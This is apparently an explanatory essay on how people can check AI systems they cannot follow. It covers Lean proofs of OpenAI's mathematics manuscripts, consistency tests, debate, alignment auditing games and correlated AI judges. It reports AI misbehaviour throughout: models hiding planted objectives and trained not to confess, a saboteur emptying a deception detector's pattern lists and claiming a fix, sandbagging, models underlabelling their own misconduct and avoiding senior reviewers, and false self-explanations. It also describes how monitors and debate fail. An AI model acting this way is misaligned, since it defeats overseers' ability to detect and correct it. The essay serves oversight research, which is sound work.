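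The positions KataGo misjudged hardly ever came up in its ordinary games, so experts would not have found its blind spot by studying those games more carefully. They needed an example, and it took a machine to find one. An amateur could see the mistake once such a position was on the board.

Reviewers can't detect other errors from a single case, even the right one. A loan officer with a whole week to review one refusal could check the income against the bank statements, and would probably find a figure the model had made up. But the officer couldn't tell from that file that spending rhythm correlates with ethnicity, because the correlation appears only across thousands of decisions.

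## Which checks work when nobody can follow the reasoning?

A loan officer who finds nothing wrong in the file may still be able to check the model's answer, because confirming an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, someone who looks for the factors of 8,051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn will fail 22 times before reaching 83. Confirming the result takes one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051, even if the factors came from a machine whose method nobody understands.

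Other claims are harder to confirm. If the machine said that 8,051 had no factor below 83, a checker would have to try all 22 smaller primes. Claims that something is absent, such as a hidden flaw in a program, often require ruling out every possibility in this way. Mathematical research written in ordinary prose can also take great effort to check. OpenAI concedes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers its attempts at ten research-level problems, that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

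Researchers have tried to make it easier to confirm a machine's answers by using formal proof, consistency tests, tests against outcomes, and debate. None of these methods requires the checker to follow how the machine got its answer, but each requires the checker to understand something else.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic from its axioms or from results it has already accepted. The user writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language. To prove that the square of an even number is even, for example, the user defines "even" as "equal to 2*k* for some whole number *k*". The user then writes an even number as 2*k* and its square as 2 × 2*k*², which fits the definition. If the user wrote 2 × *k*² by mistake, the program would reject the step.

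OpenAI uses a proof assistant called Lean. A small part of Lean, the kernel, does the final checking, so people have to trust the kernel but not the person or AI that wrote the proof. They still have to check the proof for the word "sorry", which marks an unfinished step, and for added axioms. Lean allows both, but a proof with either may prove much less than it seems to.

### The 722 manuscripts

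On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also released Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised more.

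Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, says the main results were formalised in 300 of 719 manuscripts, about 42%. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same percentage in late November, though it may have been repeating the October count.

The total had fallen to 719 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, which is a good reason to formalise the rest. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some of them to repair proofs or correct theorem statements. Infobae reports that some of the corrected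 flaws had invalidated a manuscript's conclusions.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about the majority that have no Lean version. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well, which would help people judge the successes. If 1% of the 4,000 attempts had ended in a convincing but wrong proof, and OpenAI had published all 40 as separate families, they would make up more than a tenth of the 372 families.

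Specialists will take much longer to understand the results. One of the manuscripts that does have a Lean proof claims to settle the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for many years, found the paper "impossible to read" without help from an AI. She had to ask GPT-6 Astra to assemble one of the central claims from statements scattered through the text. The proof depends on a new code with a strange recursive construction she had never seen.

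So Moshkovitz could be fairly sure a conjecture was true while having little idea why. If the proof's new code is a concept people lack, formal proof let people use the machine's result before they learned the concept.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or whether earlier work is properly credited. In August OpenAI had published ten earlier results by an internal version of Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model formalised each argument in Lean. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

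### When the paper and the proof differ

A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave Astra the following theorem, with a wrong proof, and asked it to write the argument in Lean:

If *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, then *p*(*x*) ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1.

The wrong proof factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, whereas *p*(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Astra used the correct factorisation in its Lean proof, so Lean's acceptance of that proof did not confirm the written argument.

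An AI working this way keeps revising its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. The process doesn't reward staying close to the written proof, and if the written proof is wrong, the AI has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important result. On September 8, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. The solution came with a Lean proof. In one lemma, the written version controls *m* derivatives of one function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof uses a different method from the written one and reaches a different bound.

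Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, while OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If the Lean code contains a valid proof that differs from the written one, the theorem is true, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn why are reading an argument that nobody has verified. Similarly, Claude correctly added 36 and 59 but gave a false explanation of how it had done so.

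The researchers also argue that no program can translate ordinary language into Lean faithfully in every case, because working out what an ambiguous sentence means can require solving a problem that no computer can solve. This claim concerns the worst case, so an expert may still be able to compare a single lemma with its Lean version. The researchers did so by hand, though they found the work slow and delicate.

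### What does the theorem say?

Even with a flawless Lean proof, people have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Lean will accept a proof that every natural number below zero is prime, because its natural numbers start at 0, so none are below zero and there can be no counterexample. The problem is obvious here, but people could miss it in a long theorem that includes a condition nothing satisfies, or a definition that differs slightly from the usual one.

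In November 2026, experts disagreed over such a question. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, asks mathematicians to prove that the theory "exists", roughly meaning that it can be defined rigorously, and that it has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI announced on October 26 that its model had proved existence. This result was not one of the 722 manuscripts.

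Five outside physicists assessed the claim for OpenAI. They checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, and on November 10 they said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the model's 1,147-page written proof. Because Lean checked the steps, the physicists could concentrate on what the theorem stated.

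Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, thinks the theorem isn't the one the prize asks for. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official problem description doesn't accept a weak form of existence unless the solver also establishes certain properties of the theory. He writes that OpenAI proved only this weak form. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description, calls the proof a "very important milestone". Both may be right, since a result can be important without being the one the prize asks for. Lean can't settle the disagreement, because both men could accept every line of the code.

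At the Royal Society in October, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that AI companies were doing only one part of the job, according to Hindustan Times. Judging what a statement means is less work than reading 1,147 pages, but it still requires people who know the subject well.

The bank would face the same difficulty outside mathematics. It might prove that changing the ethnicity recorded in a file never changes the model's decision. Even if the proof were correct, the model could still be unfair in the sense the bank meant, because the spending rhythm could lead it to refuse people from one ethnic group far more often than others.

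### Answers that can't all be right

No theorem will tell the bank whether a particular applicant will repay, but it can look for contradictions in the model's answers. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 45% chance of not happening. The two figures should add up to 100%, and they add up to 115%. If the true probability is *p*, the errors in the two forecasts are

(0.70 − *p*) + (0.45 − (1 − *p*)) = 0.15.

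The *p* cancels out, so the checker can tell, without knowing anything about the event, that at least one of the two forecasts is too high by 7.5 percentage points or more.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied the idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They chose tasks where people often can't give the right answer but know how certain answers should relate. In chess, for example, a player who is winning on one board is also winning on its mirror image, as long as neither side can still castle. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero and far stronger than any person, and found pairs of equivalent boards to which it gave opposite evaluations.

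They also asked GPT-4 to forecast sports records for a series of future dates. A record can only stay the same or improve, but GPT-4 sometimes predicted a worse record for a later date. In a third task, AI systems decided whether to grant bail, and the researchers found a defendant who was granted bail only after they added a felony to the criminal record. Someone with no opinion on whether this defendant deserved bail could still see that something was wrong.

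The checker has to know which answers should agree, which is easy for mirrored chessboards but can be a matter of opinion elsewhere. Suppose the bank moved every transaction in an applicant's file by a few days, left the amounts alone and found that many decisions changed. It would know the model was sensitive to timing, even though nobody at the bank had a name for the spending rhythm. But somebody would still have to decide whether timing should matter. It might matter if the new dates put rent payments before payday.

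Passing a consistency test is much weaker evidence than failing one. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question will always give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%, but the forecasts will be useless. A mistaken belief can also produce consistent answers, as in the story of the guarded diamond. If developers trained a model to pass consistency tests, it might just learn to make consistent mistakes.

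Later work suggests that results on these tests are related to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured contradictions by how much a trader could earn from them without risk. The forecaster above would think 70p a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if the event happens, and 45p a fair price for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. A trader could sell the forecaster both bets for £1.15 and would pay out £1 whatever happened. The researchers found that more consistent AI forecasters also tended to be more accurate. This tendency across forecasters doesn't show that any particular consistent forecast is right.

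### Waiting for the result

Paleka and colleagues also released a set of questions about events up to 2028, whose answers nobody could yet check for accuracy. When results do arrive in time, comparing them with predictions is usually the most convincing test. Physicists trusted Yang–Mills theory long before OpenAI's proof that it was mathematically sound, because its predictions agreed extremely closely with experiments.

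A bank can run a similar test on old loans. It trains the model on most of them and keeps the rest as *held-out data*. It then uses the model to predict which held-out borrowers repaid, and compares the predictions with what happened. A model that has only memorised its training examples will do badly. This test can also catch mistakes whose cause nobody understands. If the model predicted that 30% of a group of borrowers would default and only 10% did, it overestimated the group's risk, whatever concept it used.

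But the bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random sample of them. Suppose the model expects 40% of its refusals to default, and the bank lends to 200 of these applicants. If only 20 default, the model has been turning away many good customers. If the wrongly refused applicants mostly belong to one ethnic group, the bank also has evidence of the harm that the spending rhythm causes, even though it hasn't found the rhythm. But if the model was right, the bank will have made about 80 bad loans to learn this, and borrowers will have taken on debts they couldn't repay.

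Outcomes can also take years to appear. A model that approves 25-year mortgages may look excellent for five years because it chooses borrowers who get into trouble in year six. Developers could replace the model several times before anyone knew how well it had done. The bank may be tempted to count only missed payments in the first year, but that wouldn't show whether borrowers keep paying after that. A model trained on that measure could learn to approve loans that go bad in the second year.

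Some outcomes are too small to observe. One of OpenAI's manuscripts gives a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that breaks a signal into its frequencies. For a list of *n* numbers, the standard method takes a number of steps roughly proportional to *n* log *n*. Aaronson gives the new method's time as *n* × (log *n*)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9’s". Even for a list of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe, the new method would be faster by less than one part in a trillion under this formula. Nobody could confirm that by timing it, so people have to rely on the proof.

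Other outcomes can't be undone. The bank could test whether an agent will misuse the payment system by giving it access, but by then the money might be gone. A simulated payment system is safer, although the agent may recognise the simulation, as the models OpenAI tested often seemed to. A long record of good results covers only the kinds of cases that have come up, as with KataGo.

### Two models and a judge

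When no outcome will show in time whether a model's answer is right, a second model can look for faults in the first model's claims. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped an honest debater could expose a false claim more easily than a dishonest one could defend it.

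It helps if the debaters can narrow their disagreement. Suppose two models disagree about how much interest the bank will earn on 1,024 loans, and the judge has time to read only one loan file. The judge asks each model for the total on the first 512 loans and the total on the other 512. The models must disagree about at least one half, so the judge picks a half where they differ and splits it again. After ten rounds the dispute is about a single loan, which the judge can check.

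Khan and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler form in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Each question was about a short story and had two possible answers. Two language models that had access to the story each argued for a different answer over several rounds. The judge could not read the story, but saw the arguments and could tell which quotations came from the text.

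| Judge | Accuracy without any arguments | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
| A weaker language model | 48% | 76% |

Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because persuasive debaters might have just helped the wrong side. But these judges were able to understand the text and only lacked access to it, and the debaters could show them exact quotations. A loan officer who could see every bank statement but had no concept of the spending rhythm would have a different disadvantage.

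In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people who already had opinions about COVID-19 and climate change to judge claims on those subjects, either after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides or after consulting one adviser. Debate improved their accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. It helped people with mainstream views most, but also moved some sceptics towards the correct answer.

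Other studies have found little or no benefit from debate. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions, even though people had written the arguments. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models as judges. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned to a random side. But on tasks where the judge could see all the text the debaters could, the results were mixed when compared with letting the judge answer alone.

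In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues (2025) put participants closer to the loan officer's position by telling them that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Overall, the oversight methods they tried gave no advantage. In one of their two studies, seeing arguments for both answers helped when the AI was wrong, which is when a reviewer most needs help. In the other, people who did their own research online became more confident in the AI's answers even when those were incorrect. The researchers also reanalysed earlier work that had found better results, and concluded that its human judges had probably known things that the models didn't. Reviewers will have less of this advantage as models improve.

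These results conflict less than they might appear to. Debate seems to help when one side can point to evidence that the judge can check. Participants in the study by Khan and colleagues had access to verified quotations. Recchia and colleagues also compared people with a baseline that is harder to beat, accepting the answer of a model that is usually right.

A model can critique work without debating an opponent. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had models write critiques of code. Evaluators preferred these to critiques by people in 63% of cases involving errors that a language model had made naturally. The AI critics also invented faults. People working with an AI critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone, while reporting fewer invented ones.

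Bastounis and colleagues used AI critics in this way. They told Astra they were concerned about particular passages in the Navier–Stokes proof and asked it for discrepancies with the Lean code. Each time, Astra took a little over three minutes and named the lines of code to compare. Leading questions may well produce false alarms, so its report was useful mainly because the mathematicians could check those lines themselves. They could not have relied on it in the same way if it had found nothing.

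### When the flaw is too long to show

Narrowing down a disagreement works only if the honest debater knows which part is wrong. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 500-digit number is prime. Quick tests can show that such a number isn't prime, so the honest debater may know that the claim is false. But the judge in this example understands only division and wants to see a factor, which those tests don't reveal.

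The dishonest debater then splits the claim in two: the number has no factor below a certain size, and it has none between that size and its square root. The honest debater knows that at least one of these must be false but can't say which without finding a factor, which could take longer than the age of the universe. An honest debater who guesses wrong will attack a true claim and look foolish. Splitting the claim again makes the guess harder.

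In 2020, Barnes and Christiano named the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, which have many plausible steps and one mistake that neither side can locate. They had seen something similar when people debated. If an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge has time to check ten at random, there is a 1% chance that the faulty step is among them.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a remedy. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. They prove that an honest debater can win this game using about as much computation as the opponent. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. It isn't clear how many real arguments are like this. A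 long mathematical proof can fail because of a single wrong sign, as one of OpenAI's manuscripts did, and its author may have had no particular doubt about the wrong step.

In mathematics, formal proof handles this problem better than debate, because the proof checker Lean verifies all 1,000 steps. Nobody has an equivalent for checking the reasons a bank gives for refusing a loan.

### Correct answers and unwanted aims

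These checks all test a model's conclusions but only partly test its aims, and a misaligned model can still give correct answers. If the bank's model is optimizing for good-looking lending figures this quarter, it might predict every applicant's chance of repaying quite accurately and then approve the largest loans first. Testing its predictions wouldn't reveal this problem. A model that proves theorems could also supply only valid proofs while choosing which problems to solve according to its own aims.

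To rule out an unwanted aim with a formal proof, somebody would have to define the aim precisely and connect it to the model's calculations, and nobody can do that for a large language model today. Checking outcomes reveals an aim if the model acts on it during the test and somebody measures the effect, but a model that behaves well until it has more access would pass.

Consistency tests can reveal whether a model behaves differently when it sees signs that someone is watching. Researchers can give it the same task twice, once with those signs and once without, much as Guan and colleagues did in their intervention tests. If the behaviour changes, correct answers in the watched version are poor evidence of what the model does in the unwatched one. But a model that treats both versions as tests will behave the same way in each.

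In a debate between two models, one could argue that the other has an unwanted aim, and it might be better than a person at spotting the signs. But if they are copies of the same model, both might have that aim, and then neither would have a reason to mention it.

| Check | What a person must still understand | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | What the formal statement and its definitions mean | Invalid steps in the formal proof | A statement that isn't what people meant; mistakes in the written version |
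| Consistency tests | Which answers should agree | Contradictions | Mistakes that fit together |
| Tests against outcomes | What to measure, and whether the test cases resemble future ones | Predictions that turn out wrong | Harm that comes late, that nobody measures or that happens only outside the test |
| Debate and critique | The evidence on the disputed point | Faults that a critic can find and show to the judge | Faults that are too long to show, or that both sides leave out |

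## Can auditors and other AI systems find what people miss?

Nobody can yet prove that the bank's model has no unwanted aim, so an auditor has to look for one. The auditor could question the model for a week and find nothing, but the bank couldn't tell whether the model had no such aim or the auditor had missed it. Researchers study this problem with *auditing games*, in which one team plants a hidden aim or behaviour in a model and other teams try to find it. Because the first team knows what it planted, the researchers can count how often the others miss it.

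### Games with a planted aim

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to conceal that it pursued high scores by unintended means. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the hidden aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026). This is encouraging, but it was only one model, and the same teams can't repeat the test because they now know the answer.

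AI agents can play the same game any number of times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a summary of work from July 2025, describes an investigator agent that found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many copies at once and pooled the findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts would have a 43% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴), so the gain from pooling many was modest, perhaps because the copies pursued the same wrong ideas or because good ideas got lost in the pooling.

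Anthropic also used the same game to develop and score the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new one. The tools that mattered most were those for reading the model's internals and searching its training data, and outside auditors seldom have access to either.

Of two other agents, one wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

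### Success by tool

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, training 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. Others leaned slightly towards Russia's interests when they discussed policy. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess. They report that models in one group confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after it.

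The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation (the target), and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It finished each investigation by writing ten guesses, and a language model decided whether any matched the planted behaviour.

| Extra tool | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model gives the target many pieces of plain text to continue | 58.0% |
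| A helper model has the target write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| A helper model fixes the opening words of many of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester, using its standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Shifting the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

To investigate a model that flattered Anthropic researchers, the agent had it write the user's messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because it had seen such users in training. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and noticed the favouritism. It succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 15 of 16 on another. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped the agent find this behaviour.

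Those tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. The hardest group to audit had learned its behaviour from example conversations and then received this stronger training. For that group, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group an accidentally misaligned model would resemble.

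The agent often missed a model's problem even when it had the right evidence. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by storing the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features, found features for the input and output formats of such problems. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Shifting models' activations towards honesty often made them "admit" to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

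The scoring was also generous. It counted an agent with one correct guess and nine wrong ones as successful, but a bank that received ten such guesses about its model would still have to find out which one was true.

### Two hours with the transcripts

In a game closer to Anthropic's real audits, a person worked with an AI agent. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work and mixed them with two versions that had no such training. One saboteur was asked to repair a crashing program that checked AI outputs for signs of deception. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of suspicious patterns, so that nothing would ever match, and reported that it had fixed the problem.

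An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The tester alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on single transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost the evidence when summarising thousands of transcripts. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

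Even the two innocent models in this game misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, so the saboteurs stood out less than they would in a real audit. More importantly, though, the game was easier than a real audit because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they did. Treutlein and colleagues expect that sabotage resembling honest mistakes would be much harder to find.

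Auditors did badly in a game where another team tried to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports on five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. The auditors classified one of the five correctly and wrongly accused all three innocent models. When they could also retrain the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

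### Aims that somebody could describe

In all these games, somebody could describe the hidden behaviour before the audit began. The scoring depends on that description, because a judge compares each guess with it. Researchers could train a bank's model to refuse everyone from a certain postcode and then see whether auditors noticed. They couldn't plant the spending rhythm unless they had already discovered it, and an agent with no words for it couldn't list it among its ten guesses.

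Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on a single narrow behaviour tends to change a small, readable part of its internals, while an aim that develops gradually throughout training might produce changes that are harder to detect. On the other hand, most models with accidental faults haven't been specially trained not to confess them. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing tools, but the bank can't use them to estimate how likely an audit is to find a real problem.

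Auditing agents have found things that nobody planted. Anthropic's conversation agent found that Claude Opus 4 tends to drift into what the company calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. But judging by its name, people evidently found this pattern easy to recognise as odd once they saw it, and nobody knows what else the agent missed.

### Reading users' reactions

Audits usually happen before a model is released, but millions of people use it afterwards. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searched users' reactions for faults it hadn't thought to test for. AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed this, and picked out those in which the user's mood got worse. The judges then looked for anything ChatGPT had done that might explain the change, and grouped similar faults together.

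Conversations that soured were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro (a small program inside a spreadsheet) to delete certain data. ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant and wrote code that deleted entire rows. Nobody would have known the guess was wrong until the user ran the code and lost the data. In another, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours.

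Some faults apparently escaped the users altogether. This is plausible, since a person may leave a conversation discouraged without knowing that the advice was bad. But it is hard to verify, because a judge that looks for the cause of a user's bad mood may find one that wasn't there. OpenAI tested its judges on conversations that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 found more real faults with fewer false alarms than the older o3, and o3 did better than the even older o1.

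How much the search finds depends on how many conversations sour. Suppose 5% do, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, there would be 100 violations in the soured ones and 950 in the others. Searching only the soured conversations would miss about 90% of the violations, even if the judges made no mistakes.

Screening conversations by users' reactions would work worst for faults that people enjoy. The flattering version of GPT-4o pleased its trial users, and many conversations with it probably left them in a good mood. Users' reactions also reveal little about harm to other people. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT polished a message asking somebody for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges looked at the conversation only because the user's own messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".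 The possible victim took no part in the conversation, just as the loan applicant never talks to the bank's model.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

An upset user shows a judge where to look. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI readers can find a flaw in an argument without such a clue, when its conclusion looks acceptable. Three leading models wrote 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions. Physicists and AI systems looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning.

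Eight AI readers then judged the solutions. Their score was the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed, so guessing would give 0.5. They averaged 0.637 without the official answer and 0.796 with it, which looks like a large improvement in reading.

Nearly all of the benefit AI readers got from knowing the right answer came from comparing it with the solution's final answer. When the final answer was wrong, knowing the right one raised the readers' catch rate by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a right answer but a flawed argument, the catch rate fell by 8 points, with an interval from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise. A program that only compared final answers would score 0.888 on the whole set, better than the average AI reader, but it would catch none of those 24.

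Most of the 24 errors were harmless, such as a slip that the model later repaired. Two undermined the argument for the answer. In one, the model had to say whether a mute raises or lowers a resonance frequency of a violin. It argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down", which was correct because the frequency also falls. Two cases are weak evidence about how often readers miss a serious flaw behind a correct answer.

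A second experiment is more convincing. Yeadon and colleagues took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the readers that those answers were correct. The readers flagged far fewer of the solutions than when they had no official answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, the two strongest readers in the test, flagged 27% and 19%, down from 84% and 83%. When the researchers gave the readers sound solutions with a false official answer, the flagging rate rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new flags, the reader blamed a specific step in the middle of a solution that had no known error.

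Trusting an official answer is reasonable if the answer is reliable, but when the researchers looked closely at 99 questions from the same exam, they found that 16 had faulty official answers. Similarly, an AI reader at the bank that knew a borrower had defaulted would probably be too lenient toward whatever argument the model had given for refusing the loan.

### Asking a model to report itself

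Models could save some of this work by reporting their own misbehaviour. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models a way to report themselves to an AI or human monitor. The tasks tempted them to adopt a user's hint, use what looked like a leaked answer, or tailor advice to someone's age or another personal attribute. GPT-5 read each session and decided whether there was anything to report.

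When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that GPT-5 had flagged. The figure rose to about 87% when the instructions required them to use the reporting system at least once, and to 147% (more reports than flagged cases) when the instructions said the models' evaluation depended on using it.

In Golchin and Wetter's detailed results, models filed reports on 478 cases that GPT-5 rated as medium or high severity, but they labelled 474 of them as low and never used the label "high". This differs slightly from the paper's conclusion that models never report high-severity misbehaviour. An overseer who read only reports labelled "high" would see nothing, but reading every report would reveal some serious cases under the wrong label.

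When the models could choose among an AI monitor and a junior, senior or lead human reviewer, they mostly chose the AI or the junior, and almost never the lead. Golchin and Wetter interpret this as a preference for less scrutiny. But a model that has already called its fault minor would have little reason to involve the most senior reviewer, so the choice may result from mislabeling the fault.

The results also don't establish that the models were unwilling to report what they knew. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 suggests that a model can describe its own working inaccurately, and a model may not detect that a hint changed its answer. Either way, the overseer doesn't learn from the model that the hint mattered. Training may help. Golchin and Wetter cite work by Lee and colleagues in which training agents to report themselves reduced undetected scheming more than comparable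 outside monitors did.

### Checkers with the same blind spot

If one checker misses too much, the natural response is to add others. Suppose three checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same fault only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that 10% of faults are invisible to all three, and that each checker still misses 20% overall. On the visible faults, each misses about 11%, so the share that all three miss is

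0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11³ ≈ 0.101.

This is about 10%, more than twelve times the earlier figure, even though each checker is as good as before. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot can't bring the figure below 10%. Mistakes that checkers make on the same cases are called *correlated errors*.

Agreement between models isn't enough to show that they share blind spots, because two good models will agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the measure

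similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is what two independent models as accurate as these two would reach. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

For example, two models answer 100 four-option questions, and each gets 80 right. Independent models would both be right on 64 questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3 more, an expected agreement of 0.653. Suppose these two are right on the same 80 questions and choose the same wrong option on 10 of the other 20. They agree on 90 questions, so their similarity is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71.

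Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. A large Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although Llama had scored higher, 51% to 41%, on a multiple-choice version of the test that needed no judge. Preventing models from judging their own work therefore doesn't remove the bias.

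More recent studies estimate how many independent opinions a panel of AI judges is worth. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, then

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole set. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges called something a contradiction when it wasn't.

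Choosing judges from different companies only partly reduces shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families or instructions did not remove the shared errors. Using different models may still help, because two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

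### Checking the checker

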